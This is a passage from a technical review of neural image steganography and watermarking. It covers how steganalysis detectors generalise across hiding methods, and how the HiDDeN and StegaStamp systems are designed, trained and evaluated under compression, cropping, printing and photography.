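### When the detector has not seen the method

Sun and colleagues assume a defender who does not know which hiding method a sender uses. But their near-perfect scores come from detectors trained on images made with the method being tested, using covers from the same collection as the test images. When they changed either condition alone, performance often collapsed.

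When a StegNet detector trained on Baluja's system with ALASKA#2 covers was tested on the same system with DIV2K covers, its score fell from 0.99 to 0.03, which means it caught at most about 3% of the encoded images. For HiNet, the problem was in the opposite direction, with StegNet scoring 0.24 on ALASKA#2 covers after training on DIV2K. For PRIS, most of the neural detectors scored near 1 in both directions.

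Detectors did similarly badly when the hiding method changed. A StegNet trained on StegFormer, another of the seven systems, had an F1 score of 0.98 on StegFormer's images and 0.01 on Baluja's. Some detectors still worked on a new system if it left traces similar to those of the system they were trained on. XuNet, an early neural detector, scored 0.86 on UDH and 0.88 on HiNet after training on a system called CRoSS. F1 depends on the threshold for flagging an image, so a defender with a few examples from the new source might recover part of the loss by adjusting it. The scores as they stand show that these detectors learned the traces of particular systems and cameras more than any general sign of hidden data.

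New examples may not be hard to get. Sun and colleagues needed half an hour or less to train a detector, while most of the hiding systems took 13 hours or more to train. *Your Secrets Are Showing* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which as few as 50 pairs of cover and encoded images were enough to train an effective detector for one system.

### Reading the secret with someone else's decoder

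Liu, Yu and colleagues asked whether an outsider could see what a hidden picture showed, as well as detect it. They trained HiNet in the usual way, then applied its decoder to images from ten other systems, including Baluja's and UDH. HiNet's training used neither those systems nor their encoded images, so the outsider needs only the encoded image they want to read.

The recovered pictures were poor copies with the cover still showing through, so PSNR is not much use for judging them. Liu, Yu and colleagues instead used DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, to search for each picture's original among all the secrets in the test. The 5,000 COCO photographs make 2,500 pairs of cover and secret, so random guessing would put the right picture first 0.04% of the time.

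| Hiding system | Right secret ranked first | Right secret in the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ectformer | 64.56% | 87.12% |
| URSMamba | 35.20% | 68.20% |
| UDH | 23.32% | 56.44% |
| StegFormer | 0.72% | 5.52% |
| Baluja | 0.60% | 8.04% |

These five systems include the most and least exposed of the ten. Baluja's was the least exposed by the first measure, but its rate of 0.60% was still 15 times that of guessing. A variant of the HiNet decoder, trained with more emphasis on fine texture, ranked the right secret first for 96.6% of URSMamba's images but only 0.32% of Baluja's.

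It is surprising that an unrelated decoder works at all, given that Hayes and Danezis's Alice should have learned a code that only Bob could decode. But a network can store the bits of a message in any order, while the parts of a picture have a natural order. Networks made of small filters tend to store each part of the secret at the same place in the cover. Li and colleagues found that cropping out part of an image encoded by Baluja's network or UDH destroys the corresponding part of the secret. Two separately trained systems therefore already share a layout, and one can decode the other's images if they use roughly similar patterns.

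Liu, Yu and colleagues computed the frequency content of the residuals from 11 systems, including HiNet, and found that most favoured middle and high frequencies. Mallet and Bas found that HiNet's changes to the cover correlated most strongly with the low-frequency part of the secret. Both findings would fit if the networks write the coarse content of the secret into the fine detail of the cover, but Liu, Yu and colleagues say that the precise mechanism remains an open question.

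### What the capacity costs

Hiding more pictures changes the cover more. In Li and colleagues' tests, the PSNR of images encoded by Baluja's method fell from about 38 dB with one hidden picture to 36 with two, 34 with three and 31 with four.

Capacity alone does not explain the detection rates, though. A fresh detector caught Yedroudj and colleagues' first system at least 96% of the time when it hid only 0.2 bits per pixel. Baluja's networks hid much more, yet SRM caught them only 80% of the time.

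Even a detector that is right about only 80% of single images could expose someone who regularly sends hidden pictures. If its errors are independent, a majority vote over nine images from the same sender is right about 98% of the time. Screening everyone's uploads to a platform is harder if few of them hide anything. If one image in 10,000 held a hidden picture, a detector that was right 99% of the time would raise about 100 false alarms for every correct one.

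High capacity also makes it hard to protect the content by encrypting it first. Baluja mentions encryption as a standard remedy when the secret shows in the residual. But an encrypted picture looks like random noise, which his networks recovered badly, and standard encryption generally turns small errors in the received data into large errors in the decrypted picture. His system fits a whole photograph into the cover because photographs are predictable and the recipient will accept an imperfect copy, and encryption removes both advantages. Mallet and Bas point out that most of the invertible systems use no secret key, so anyone who has the published HiNet weights can recover what someone else has hidden with them.

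## HiDDeN: messages that survive image damage

Zhu and colleagues built HiDDeN to cope with cropped or recompressed images, which neither Baluja nor Hayes and Danezis had trained their networks to do. Zhu and colleagues intended the design for both steganography and watermarking.

### A message at every pixel

HiDDeN's encoder starts with four convolutional layers that turn the cover image into 64 features per pixel. It then places a complete copy of the message at every pixel position. With a colour image and a 30-bit message, each position holds 97 numbers: the 64 features, the 30 bits and the three original colour values. Another convolutional layer mixes these numbers, and a final layer converts the result into the colours of the encoded image.

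Unlike Hayes and Danezis's Alice, HiDDeN accepts images of any size, because its filters slide over the picture. It also has far fewer weights. Huang and Wu (2022), in *Image data hiding with multi-scale autoencoder network*, count about 0.41 million weights, compared with about 13 million in Alice's fully connected layer alone.

Copying the message also limits where the encoder can store it. Each new colour value depends on the message and on the cover's pixels up to five positions away. Except near the borders, the encoder has no information about a pixel's position in the image, so it cannot assign different bits to different regions. Training therefore favours a pattern that repeats the message across the whole image.

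The decoder's eight convolutional layers produce one feature per message bit at every position. The decoder averages each feature over the whole image, and a last layer turns the averages into numbers, which Zhu and colleagues round to 0 or 1 when they test the system. Averaging works for any image size and combines weak evidence from many places. If a crop leaves only 3.5% of the image, the decoder has about 1/29 as many positions to average. If the errors at different positions were independent, the averages would be about five times noisier, but no part of the message would be missing.

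The copies use a lot of memory when the message is long. *SteganoGAN* gives the example of hiding 1 bit per pixel in an image of 360 by 480 pixels. Each of the 172,800 positions would need a copy of a 172,800-bit message, or about 30 billion numbers in total. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem in their steganography test by cutting large images into small patches and hiding a separate part of the message in each.

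The noise layer, between the encoder and the decoder, damages the encoded image and has no trainable weights. The discriminator resembles the decoder but has only three convolutional layers. Zhu and colleagues trained the networks on 10,000 COCO photographs with random messages. They went through the photographs 200 times, or 400 when they used several kinds of damage.

### The loss, and a slip in its definition

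The encoder and decoder train together to minimise

loss = message error + λ₁ × image error + λ₂ × log(1 − A(encoded image))

message error = ‖original message − decoded message‖² / number of message bits

image error = ‖cover image − encoded image‖² / number of pixel values

Here A is the discriminator's output, a number between 0 and 1. The discriminator trains at the same time to minimise its own loss:

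log(1 − A(cover image)) + log A(encoded image)

Zhu and colleagues define A as the probability that an image is encoded, but under that definition both formulas reward the wrong behaviour. The encoder would do best by making images that the discriminator recognised as encoded, since log(1 − A) falls as A rises. The discriminator would do best by labelling covers as encoded and encoded images as covers.

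As printed, the two adversarial terms work only if A is the probability that an image is a cover. Huang and Wu use the same term for their encoder and define A this way. Keeping the original definition and putting a minus sign in front of every logarithm would also fix the error, and would make the discriminator's loss the same as Eve's in Hayes and Danezis's system. The error is probably only in the paper, because the discriminator clearly helped in the experiments.

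For watermarking, Zhu and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.7 and λ₂ to 0.001. Even with λ₂ this small, the discriminator prevented the visible artefacts that appeared in images from a separately tuned system trained without it.

### Hiding 52 bits in each patch

For steganography, Zhu and colleagues left out the noise layer and hid 52 bits in each greyscale patch of 16 by 16 pixels, or 0.203 bits per pixel. They tested the system on BOSS photographs of 512 by 512 pixels. Each photograph has 1,024 patches, so it holds 53,248 bits, about 6.7 kilobytes.

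The decoder misread fewer than one bit in 100,000. An error rate of one in 100,000 would average one wrong bit for every two full photographs, so a sender who needed a perfect copy would have to add an error-correcting code. Hayes and Danezis's system misread about one bit in 500 at 0.1 bits per pixel. HiDDeN made fewer errors with twice as much data, and its encoded images looked much closer to their covers. Zhu and colleagues attribute the better images to the convolutional encoder. They did not compare how easily a detector could identify the two systems' encoded images.

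Others have had trouble matching these error rates. Huang and Wu could not match them with 64 bits in a colour block of 128 by 128 pixels, even though that is 64 times the area of Zhu and colleagues' patches. They reduced the message to 32 bits, and the decoder then misread about 0.01% of bits on BOSS, 0.2% on ImageNet and 0.9% on a collection of internet memes. The problem may come from the public reimplementation of HiDDeN they started from, whose developer reports not having fully reproduced the original results. A larger block also doesn't automatically hold more, because the encoder writes the same message at every position and all its bits have to pass through the same 64 features.

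Huang and Wu also found that HiDDeN spreads its changes evenly, including over smooth areas that HUGO avoids, such as a plain white wall. When they amplified the residual, they could see the boundaries between blocks.

### Secrecy that depends on unknown weights

Zhu and colleagues tested secrecy with ATS, the detector that builds its own training set by hiding more messages in the suspect images. For each method, they gave it 250 cover images and 250 encoded images.

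In one test, ATS had access to the encoder that made the suspect images. In another, it had only the design, the training settings and the training photographs. For the second test, Zhu and colleagues trained five systems with different random starting weights and let ATS use them to build its training set. They then tested ATS on images from a sixth system that it had no access to.

| Hiding method | ATS accuracy |
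|---|---|
| HiDDeN, with the trained weights | 98% |
| HUGO | 70% |
| WOW | 68% |
| S-UNIWARD | 68% |
| HiDDeN, with five differently seeded systems | 50% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that each training run produces its own distortion patterns, and that ATS cannot detect them without the trained system. They suggest this is an advantage over hand-designed methods, which always hide data by the same rules.

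The comparison between 50% and 70% favors HiDDeN, though, because ATS had HUGO's public rules but not the secret HiDDeN encoder used in the last row. When ATS could use the actual hiding method in every case, it was right 98% of the time about HiDDeN and at most 70% of the time about the others. Anyone who planned to publish the encoder, or feared that a recipient might leak it, would have been safer with HUGO.

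The 98% figure also shows that HiDDeN's images differ statistically from ordinary photographs. Nothing suggests that the sixth system left fainter traces than the one ATS caught. ATS more likely failed because it relies on messages changing an image in the same way, and the five other encoders' messages changed images differently from the sixth's. A detector that works differently might still find something common to all six.

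The test was also small. If ATS judged all 500 images, chance could move its score by about four percentage points in either direction. The 50% result covers only one held-out system and one detector. The gap between HUGO and the other two hand-designed methods is too small to distinguish from chance.

### Other detectors without the weights

*SteganoGAN* describes a similar experiment with a neural detector. The researchers trained several copies of their system from different random seeds, trained the detector on images from some of the copies, and tested it on images from a copy left out of its training. The detector did better as messages grew longer. At 2 bits per pixel, it scored about 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

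Training on more copies brought no clear improvement, which the paper takes as a sign that an outsider would struggle without the exact weights. Alternatively, the copies may have shared some traces that the detector could learn from a single copy. The messages were about ten times as dense as HiDDeN's, so the 0.8 result can't be used to estimate how detectable HiDDeN's messages would be.

*Multitask Identity-Aware Image Steganography via Minimax Optimization* (2021) reports a test on a version of HiDDeN modified to hide whole pictures of faces. Two neural detectors trained on this version's images detected it 100% of the time. When the researchers trained the same detectors only on four other hiding systems, DLHR still scored 89% but Yedroudj-Net scored 54%, so how safe HiDDeN seemed depended on the detector. The modified version was an easy target because its encoded images had a PSNR of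 only 19 dB.

Later researchers treat a detector trained on a substitute system as a real threat. *Neural Cover Selection for Image Steganography* (2024) assumes an attacker who knows the design of the hiding network but not its weights, and who trains a substitute network to produce examples for training a detector. The detector was trained on pictures of celebrities' faces and tested on pictures of dogs. Detection rates fell significantly when the researchers added a steganalysis network's output to the loss used for hiding, so keeping the weights secret had not been enough to protect the images.

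Secret weights make an attacker's work harder, but Yedroudj and colleagues' objection to reusing the same weights for every image also applies to HiDDeN. An attacker who obtains enough labelled examples can train a detector without having the encoder.

### Simulating damage during training

For watermarking, Zhu and colleagues hid only 30 bits in colour images of 128 by 128 pixels. They stored the images as one brightness channel, Y, and two colour channels, U and V. They trained one system without damaging the images, six with one type of damage each, and one with a mixture of damage types.

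Crop keeps a random square of the image and discards the rest. In training, the square was 3.5% of the area, so the decoder got a piece of about 24 by 24 pixels and no information about where it came from. Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, which weakens fine detail.

Dropout and cropout replace parts of the encoded image with the matching parts of the cover image. Dropout replaces individual pixels at random, while cropout keeps one square of the encoded image and replaces everything else. At the strength used in training, both keep 30% of the encoded pixels. Someone trying to remove a watermark would rarely have the original cover, so these are harsh tests more than realistic attacks.

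Restoring pixels to their values in the cover image makes decoding harder than blacking them out, because the decoder cannot identify which pixels have lost their data. Suppose a code stores one bit in the last binary digit of each pixel, and 70% of the pixels are lost. If the lost pixels are black, the decoder can ignore them, and an ideal error-correcting code could deliver 0.3 bits per pixel. If they hold their original values, half of them still match the message by chance. The decoder then gets 35% of the bits wrong and cannot identify which ones, so even an ideal code could deliver only about 0.07 bits per pixel.

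### Two substitutes for JPEG

The decoder's errors can pass back to the encoder through crop, blur, dropout and cropout, but not through JPEG's rounding, because the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that rounding a coefficient limits how much information it can carry, so they could imitate JPEG by restricting which coefficients carried any information.

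Both of HiDDeN's substitutes for JPEG apply the same cosine transform as JPEG to each block of 8 by 8 pixels. JPEG-Mask then keeps 43 of the block's 192 coefficients, the 25 lowest-frequency ones from the brightness channel and the nine lowest from each colour channel, and sets the rest to zero. This is the same as multiplying each coefficient by 1 or 0, so the derivative is 1 for the coefficients it keeps and 0 for those it discards. The encoder therefore learns to store the message in the coefficients that survive.

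JPEG-Drop sets coefficients to zero at random, with a higher probability for those that JPEG rounds in larger steps. The encoder can still use middle frequencies, but it cannot depend on any one of them.

Real JPEG rounds the coefficients it keeps, but neither substitute does. With a rounding step of 16, changing a coefficient by 3 alters the stored value only about three times in 16. JPEG-Mask preserves the same change in full if the coefficient is among the 43 it keeps. An encoder could therefore do well in training by making low-frequency changes that are too small to survive real JPEG compression. The public reimplementation of HiDDeN had an error rate of only about 1% under its simulated JPEG, whereas Zhu and colleagues' system misread about 15% of bits after real JPEG compression. The two systems were trained separately, but the gap is in the expected direction.

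### What survived

The system trained without simulated damage decoded only 50% of bits correctly from cropped and JPEG-compressed images, which is no better than guessing. Training with simulated JPEG compression raised the accuracy on real JPEGs to 85%. On cropout, the system trained only for that type of damage reached 97%, and the system trained on a mixture of damage types reached 94%.

If errors are independent, a 30-bit message arrives intact 40% of the time at 97% bit accuracy, 16% of the time at 94%, and less than 1% of the time at 85%. With an ideal error-correcting code, 30 bits at 85% accuracy could carry at most about 12 bits of reliable data. HiDDeN's messages were partly readable after JPEG compression, but not reliably enough for a photographer to identify her pictures.

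Robustness usually required larger changes to the picture. The table gives each system's PSNR for the brightness channel and the equivalent typical change per pixel, in levels out of 255.

| Damage in training | Brightness PSNR | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 dB | 1.5 |
| Dropout, 30% kept | 42.5 dB | 1.9 |
| Cropout, 30% kept | 47.2 dB | 1.1 |
| Crop, 3.5% kept | 35.2 dB | 4.4 |
| Gaussian blur, width 2 | 40.6 dB | 2.4 |
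| JPEG-Mask | 30.1 dB | 8.0 |
| JPEG-Drop | 28.8 dB | 9.3 |
| Mixture | 33.6 dB | 5.4 |

The JPEG systems changed the brightness most. They could not use most of the high frequencies, where people notice changes least, so they made stronger changes at lower ones. Training with Cropout did not lower the PSNR of the brightness channel, but it lowered that of both colour channels by about 5 dB compared with training without damage, so that system seems to have moved much of the message into colour. The system trained on the mixture changed brightness less than those trained on either JPEG substitute alone, perhaps because only some of its training batches went through a JPEG substitute.

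Zhu and colleagues describe the encoded images as visually indistinguishable from their covers, but they report no test with viewers. A change of 8 or 9 levels is large in a smooth area such as a clear sky.

### The comparison with Digimarc

Zhu and colleagues found no open-source version of a recent watermarking method, so they compared HiDDeN with Digimarc, a closed-source commercial product. Digimarc reports only whether it read a watermark, so they could not measure its bit accuracy. They had to apply it to each image by hand, and used ten images.

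To compare HiDDeN with Digimarc, Zhu and colleagues estimated that a Digimarc watermark holds 64 bits. Digimarc recommends images of at least 256 by 256 pixels, so it stores about half as many bits per pixel as HiDDeN. HiDDeN could use its extra capacity for an error-correcting code. In preliminary experiments, a suitable code recovered the whole message when up to 5% of the bits were wrong, but recovered fewer than 10% of messages when 10% or more were wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore counted a bit accuracy of 95% or more as a success and 90% or less as a failure, which makes HiDDeN's 85% on JPEG a failure.

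HiDDeN did better than Digimarc against heavy cropping and dropout. When cropping left a tenth of the image area, both the specialised HiDDeN system and the one trained on the mixture had at least 95% accuracy, while Digimarc could not read any of its ten watermarks. When dropout kept a tenth of the encoded pixels, the specialised system again had at least 95% accuracy and Digimarc again failed completely. Digimarc did better against blur and JPEG, which Zhu and colleagues suggest is because watermarking tools commonly work directly on spatial frequencies, whereas they had built no such knowledge into HiDDeN.

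HiDDeN's advantage in these tests came partly from altering the images' brightness much more than Digimarc did. Digimarc's brightness PSNR was 62 dB, a typical change of 0.2 levels, compared with 5.4 levels for the HiDDeN system trained on the mixture. Digimarc put most of its changes into one colour channel, where its PSNR of 38 dB was close to HiDDeN's 39 dB. A stronger Digimarc mark might have survived more cropping.

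### Damage that training leaves out

Zhu and colleagues say the system trained without damage failed because its training did not reward robustness. Its loss was as low for a fragile code as for a durable one. Adding cropping to training raised the loss for codes that cropping would destroy, and adding a JPEG substitute raised it for codes that depended on high frequencies. The substitute had to remove much of the same information as JPEG, but it did not have to match JPEG exactly.

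The results for the mixture fit this explanation if its training included crop. The paper's supplement lists undamaged images, both JPEG substitutes, and two strengths each of dropout, blur and cropout, but it lists the cropout strengths twice and leaves out crop. The second cropout entry is probably a misprint for crop, since the main text describes the mixture as containing every type of damage. If the list were correct, the mixture's success with cropped images would show that robustness can also carry over from one kind of damage to another.

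A mixture of distortions can be hard to learn. In the public reimplementation, the system trained on several distortions misread 21% of its bits, while those trained on a single distortion misread 0.5% to 6.5%. Its mixture also included resizing, and an early version of the program applied the distortions in sequence instead of choosing one for each batch, which may have made the test much harder.

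Real JPEG files also vary more than the substitutes did. *Image Generation Network for Covert Transmission in Online Social Network* (2022) notes that rounding tables change with the quality setting and the image's content. Networks can therefore overfit to HiDDeN's simulation and fail on files from actual platforms. This matters because social media sites routinely compress uploads but very rarely add noise to them, as *Towards Robust Data Hiding Against (JPEG) Compression* (2021) notes.

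Researchers have since found several ways to bring training closer to real files. Some imitate every step of JPEG with smooth functions, and others mix batches of real and simulated compression. Another group trains the encoder and decoder in separate stages, so that no derivative has to pass through JPEG. *Towards Robust Data Hiding Against (JPEG) Compression* has a simpler solution, which treats the effect of JPEG as noise added to the image:

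damaged image = encoded image + [JPEG version − encoded image]

The training program calculates the bracketed term with real JPEG software, then treats it as a constant. The two copies of the encoded image cancel, so the decoder receives exactly what a real JPEG file would contain. The program ignores the bracketed term when it calculates derivatives, so the decoder's errors pass straight back to the encoder. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported that this method was the most robust to JPEG compression so far.

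The method still covers only the kinds of damage that the designer includes in training. Zhu and colleagues left contrast changes and geometric distortions such as rotation for future work, and both occur when someone photographs a printed picture. *StegaStamp* (Tancik, 2020) added simulated printing and photography to the training.

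## StegaStamp: messages that survive printing and photography

Tancik and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built StegaStamp so that a phone could read a link from an ordinary-looking printed picture, the way it reads a QR code. Their examples include a photograph on a market stall that links to details of the farm, and portraits of professors in a university lobby that link to their web pages.

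### From link to photograph and back

The system first gives the link a unique string of bits, as a URL shortener does. An encoder hides 100 bits in a 400-by-400-pixel picture, which someone prints or shows on a screen. When someone photographs the picture with a phone, a detector finds it in the photograph, software straightens it back into a 400-by-400 square, and a decoder reads the bits.

The encoder is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image in steps, here to 25 by 25 positions, and then enlarges it again. Connections between the two halves carry fine detail across. The encoder outputs the residual, which the program adds to the cover image.

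HiDDeN placed a complete copy of the message at every pixel. StegaStamp instead uses a fully connected layer to expand the 100 bits into a 50 by 50 grid with three numbers at each position, then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Different parts of the grid can hold different mixtures of the bits, so the encoder can store different bits in different regions of the image. The decoder also ends in fully connected layers, which tie the system to one image size.

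Straightening is never exact, so the decoder first makes its own correction. A small network called a spatial transformer takes the picture and outputs six numbers that describe a shift, rotation, scaling and skew. The decoder applies this transformation to the picture before extracting the message.

The detector is BiSeNet, an existing network that labels the regions of a picture. Tancik and colleagues retrained it on encoded images pasted at random into larger photographs. Software then fits a four-sided shape to each region the detector finds and uses the corners to correct the perspective.

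### Simulating a printer and a camera

During training, every encoded image passes through a series of random distortions before it reaches the decoder. The table lists them in order, with brightness and colour converted to levels out of 255.

| Distortion | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Perspective | each corner moves up to 40 pixels, or 10% of the image's width |
| Motion blur | a straight smear 3 to 7 pixels wide, in any direction |
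| Defocus | Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1 to 3 pixels |
| Colour shift | up to 26 levels up or down in each channel |
| Desaturation | any mixture of the colour image and its grey version |
| Contrast and brightness | values multiplied by 0.5 to 1.5, then shifted by up to 77 levels |
| Camera noise | standard deviation of up to 51 levels |
| JPEG | quality setting of 50 to 100 |

The changes of perspective look small but destroy fine patterns. A pixel in the warped image usually falls between pixels of the original, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest. If a code adds 2 to one pixel and subtracts 2 from the next, the two changes cancel out halfway between them.

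JPEG's rounding again needed a substitute with a useful derivative. Tancik and colleagues borrowed one from research on adversarial examples. If x is a coefficient that JPEG has already divided by its step size, the substitute replaces rounding with

q(x) = x³ if x is between −0.5 and 0.5, and q(x) = x otherwise

Actual rounding turns 0.4 into 0, with a derivative of zero. Cubing turns it into 0.064, which is close to 0, but the derivative at 0.4 is 3 × 0.4² = 0.48. Gradient descent can therefore increase the coefficient until it would survive rounding.

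Above 0.5, the substitute doesn't round, and neither did HiDDeN's two substitutes. The missing rounding probably matters less in StegaStamp, because a code that survives the heavy blur and noise can't depend on very small differences.

### The loss, the schedule and the patterns at the edges

The encoder and decoder train to minimise a sum of four terms:

loss = λ_R × residual size + λ_P × perceptual difference + λ_C × discriminator term + λ_M × message error

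The residual size is the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. The perceptual difference, LPIPS, compares the features that a trained vision network extracts from the cover and encoded images, which matches human judgement better than comparing pixels does. The discriminator gives each image an unbounded score instead of a probability, and the encoder learns to bring the scores of encoded images close to those of covers. The message error is the cross entropy, which for each bit is −log of the probability that the decoder gave to the bit's correct value.

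These terms did not train well when all applied from the start. Tancik and colleagues kept the three image weights at zero until the decoder was reading the message accurately, then raised them steadily. They also started every distortion at zero strength and increased the perspective distortion most slowly, because training was most sensitive to it. Starting the image weights at zero probably helped because an untrained decoder can't read any residual. Changing the picture then brings no benefit, so the image terms would push the encoder towards changing nothing.

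Similar schedules are still in use. *Signpost Watermarking* (2026) describes a system that trains on a single cover image until the decoder gets more than 90% of the bits right, then on the full set of images. It adds distortions when accuracy reaches 95%. Once accuracy passes 98% with the distortions on, it phases in the image-quality terms over 100,000 steps.

The trained encoder also drew distracting patterns along the edges of the image, which its designers had not planned. Tancik and colleagues suggest that these may have helped with localisation. This is plausible, since a known pattern at each edge would show how far a warp had moved that edge, and the decoder needs this information to align the picture. They report no test of the idea, such as covering the patterns to see whether the decoder's alignment got worse.

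The loss had no term for markers. Training presumably produced the patterns because they lowered the message error by more than they raised the image terms. Tancik and colleagues reduced them with a penalty on image changes that is highest at the edges and falls off smoothly towards the centre. Later researchers made markers on purpose. *Learning Invisible Markers for Hidden Codes in Offline to Online Photography* (2022) points out that existing methods needed to be given the positions of the picture's four corners, and trains networks to add faint markers for locating the picture.

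### 1,890 photographs

For the main test, Tancik and colleagues hid random 100-bit messages in 105 images from ImageNet. They printed each encoded image on three printers, displayed it on three screens, and photographed every version with three cameras, for 1,890 photographs. On average, the decoder read 98.7% of the bits correctly. The table gives the mean for each of the 18 combinations.

| Camera | Enterprise printer | Consumer printer | Commercial press | Monitor | Laptop | Phone screen |
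|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 95.9% | 98.1% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| Phone | 96.8% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| DSLR | 97.0% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

None of these devices were used in training, which relied only on simulated distortions. The enterprise printer gave the worst results with every camera, even a good DSLR.

Tancik and colleagues tested under easier conditions than everyday use, in a darkroom with fixed lighting, with the prints in a rig and the cameras on tripods. They also cropped the photographs by hand, so the 98.7% figure doesn't measure the detector's performance. In separate trials with handheld phone video, indoors and outdoors, accuracy was generally high when the detector located the picture precisely, but the detector missed it in some frames. The researchers identify the detector as the system's weak point. Missed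 frames are tolerable when reading a link, because one good frame is enough.

### A distortion network learned from photographs

A network can also learn a camera's effects from real photographs. For *Light Field Messaging with Deep Photographic Steganography*, Wengrowski and Dana (2019) displayed pictures on five screens and photographed them with five cameras, collecting more than a million photographs. They spent seven days training a network to turn an original picture into its photographed version, then fixed the network's weights and placed it between an encoder and a decoder.

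The system hid 1,024 bits as a grid of 32 by 32 squares. When trained without the distortion network, the decoder misread about 50% of the bits on all five pairs of devices tested. When trained with it, the decoder misread 7.4% when the camera faced the screen and 14.1% at an angle of 45 degrees.

On devices outside the training set, the error rate depended mostly on the camera. It was 7% to 9% with a Sony and 18% to 20% with a Nikon. Zhang and colleagues call the method's performance unsatisfactory, especially on unknown devices, and object to the resources needed to train on 1.9 terabytes of photographs. The Sony results are about as good as those on familiar devices, so the criticism about unknown devices applies only to the Nikon.

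### The comparison on printed images

Tancik and colleagues compared StegaStamp with three earlier systems, using the consumer printer and the phone camera. They also trained three versions of StegaStamp without some of the distortions. "Pixelwise" covers colour changes, noise and JPEG compression, while "spatial" covers perspective and blur.

| System | Bit accuracy on prints |
|---|---|
| Baluja | 0.51 |
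| Light Field Messaging | 0.61 |
| HiDDeN | 0.65 |
| StegaStamp, no distortions in training | 0.49 |
| StegaStamp, pixelwise only | 0.51 |
| StegaStamp, spatial only | 0.89 |
| StegaStamp, all distortions | 0.99 |

None of the three earlier systems was designed for prints, and Tancik and colleagues had to adapt two of them. They retrained Baluja's networks to hide a 10 by 10 grid of black and white squares instead of a photograph. For Light Field Messaging, they repeated each bit in nine squares and averaged the results. They left HiDDeN at its original 30 bits in 128 by 128 pixels, because its accuracy dropped sharply when they trained it on StegaStamp's task.

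The three reduced versions of StegaStamp are better evidence for why it works, because they share one architecture and differ only in training. Training with only colour changes, noise and JPEG left accuracy at chance, while training with only perspective and blur raised it to 0.89. In simulated tests, the perspective and blur version also became more robust to JPEG, although its training did not include JPEG. Tancik and colleagues suggest that JPEG may affect images somewhat like blur. Both remove high spatial frequencies, so a code that uses lower frequencies to survive one should also survive the other.

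HiDDeN did better than the pixelwise version even though its training also left out perspective distortion. Its shorter message and its decoder may both have helped. The decoder averages evidence over the whole picture and doesn't need each part of the code to be in an exact place.

Light Field Messaging scored 0.93 when the same test used a phone screen instead of paper. Its distortion network imitated screens closely but had not been trained on prints, which would have been even harder to collect. StegaStamp's simulation was cruder, with generic noise and one colour change for the whole picture, but its wide range of distortions seems to have included those that real printers and cameras produce.

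### From 100 bits to 56

Accuracy alone can't compare systems that hide messages of different lengths in images of different sizes. Tancik and colleagues therefore estimated how much reliable information each image could carry with ideal error correction. If the decoder reads a bit correctly with probability p, that bit is worth

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is zero, since guessing provides no information. At p = 0.99 it is 1 − 0.014 − 0.066, or about 0.92, so a hundred such bits carry about 92 bits of information. The image has 0.16 million pixels, so StegaStamp carries about 570 bits per megapixel, close to the paper's figure of 571. HiDDeN at 65% accuracy carries 125 bits per megapixel, or only about 2 bits in each of its small images.

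Light Field Messaging reaches 1,109 bits per megapixel on a screen, almost twice StegaStamp's figure on paper. It uses a smaller image, which raises the density without lengthening the message. Its listed figure for prints, 287, is inconsistent with an accuracy of 61%, which would give only about 60.

StegaStamp uses a standard error-correcting code called BCH. Of the 100 bits, 56 hold the link's identifier and 40 are redundant check bits. The decoder recovers the identifier exactly if fewer than five bits are wrong. If too many are wrong, the correction fails and the software discards that frame.

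Fifty-six bits can distinguish 2⁵⁶, or 72 quadrillion, links. That is about 700 times Tancik and colleagues' upper limit of 100 trillion images on the internet. With a 50-bit message, the check bits would leave room for fewer than a billion links.

StegaStamp aimed for at least 95% bit accuracy, but an average of 95% would not be enough to read messages reliably. If errors were independent, more than half the messages would have five or more wrong bits. At the measured average of 98.7%, about 99% of messages would get through. But real errors cluster in bad photographs. When the webcam photographed the enterprise printer's output, a quarter of the pictures had 94% accuracy or less, which left too many errors for the code to correct.

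### What the message does to the picture

StegaStamp is robust because it changes the picture heavily. The table gives the PSNR and the root-mean-square change, in levels out of 255, for each of four versions that Tancik and colleagues trained with different message lengths.

| Message length | PSNR | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 29.9 dB | 8 |
| 100 bits | 28.5 dB | 10 |
| 150 bits | 26.5 dB | 12 |
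| 200 bits | 21.8 dB | 21 |

StegaStamp uses 100-bit messages because the damage at 150 and 200 bits was much easier to see. Even at 100 bits, the residual is sometimes visible in large smooth areas, though it is often very subtle in detailed texture. As with HiDDeN's JPEG systems, the encoder can't rely on fine patterns and has to make broader, stronger changes.

In a comparison with the other systems, StegaStamp's PSNR was 27.3 dB. HiDDeN's was 31.1 dB at its native image size but 24.6 dB after enlargement to 400 by 400 pixels. Tancik and colleagues conclude that StegaStamp's images are the closest to their originals at full resolution. The enlargement puts HiDDeN at a disadvantage, because enlarging a small image blurs it whether or not it holds a message.

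In *Robust Invisible Hyperlinks in Physical Photographs Based on 3D Rendering Attacks*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2019) added a loss term that steers changes into rough texture. With 100-bit messages, their images had a PSNR of 28.6 dB, compared with 27.2 dB for StegaStamp in their own tests. With 200 bits, PSNR was still 28.0 dB and bit accuracy was 96.6%, so messages of that length need not cause the steep drop seen in StegaStamp. However, they simulated much milder changes of perspective, with rotations of at most two degrees around each axis.

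### Outside the darkroom

StegaStamp's simulated colour changes apply equally to the whole picture, but a lamp or a shadow affects one part more than another. Jia and colleagues added a rendered spotlight to training, with the even reflection of a matt surface and the highlights of a glossy one. They photographed 50 images from each system under real lights and counted how often they recovered the whole message after error correction.

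| Light | StegaStamp | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 90% | 100% |
| Moderate | 60% | 100% |
| Strong | 15% | 85% |

The groups were small. The percentages are consistent with 10 photographs in slight light and 20 in each of the other conditions, so the last row would be 3 successes against 17. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but the competing system's designers reported it.

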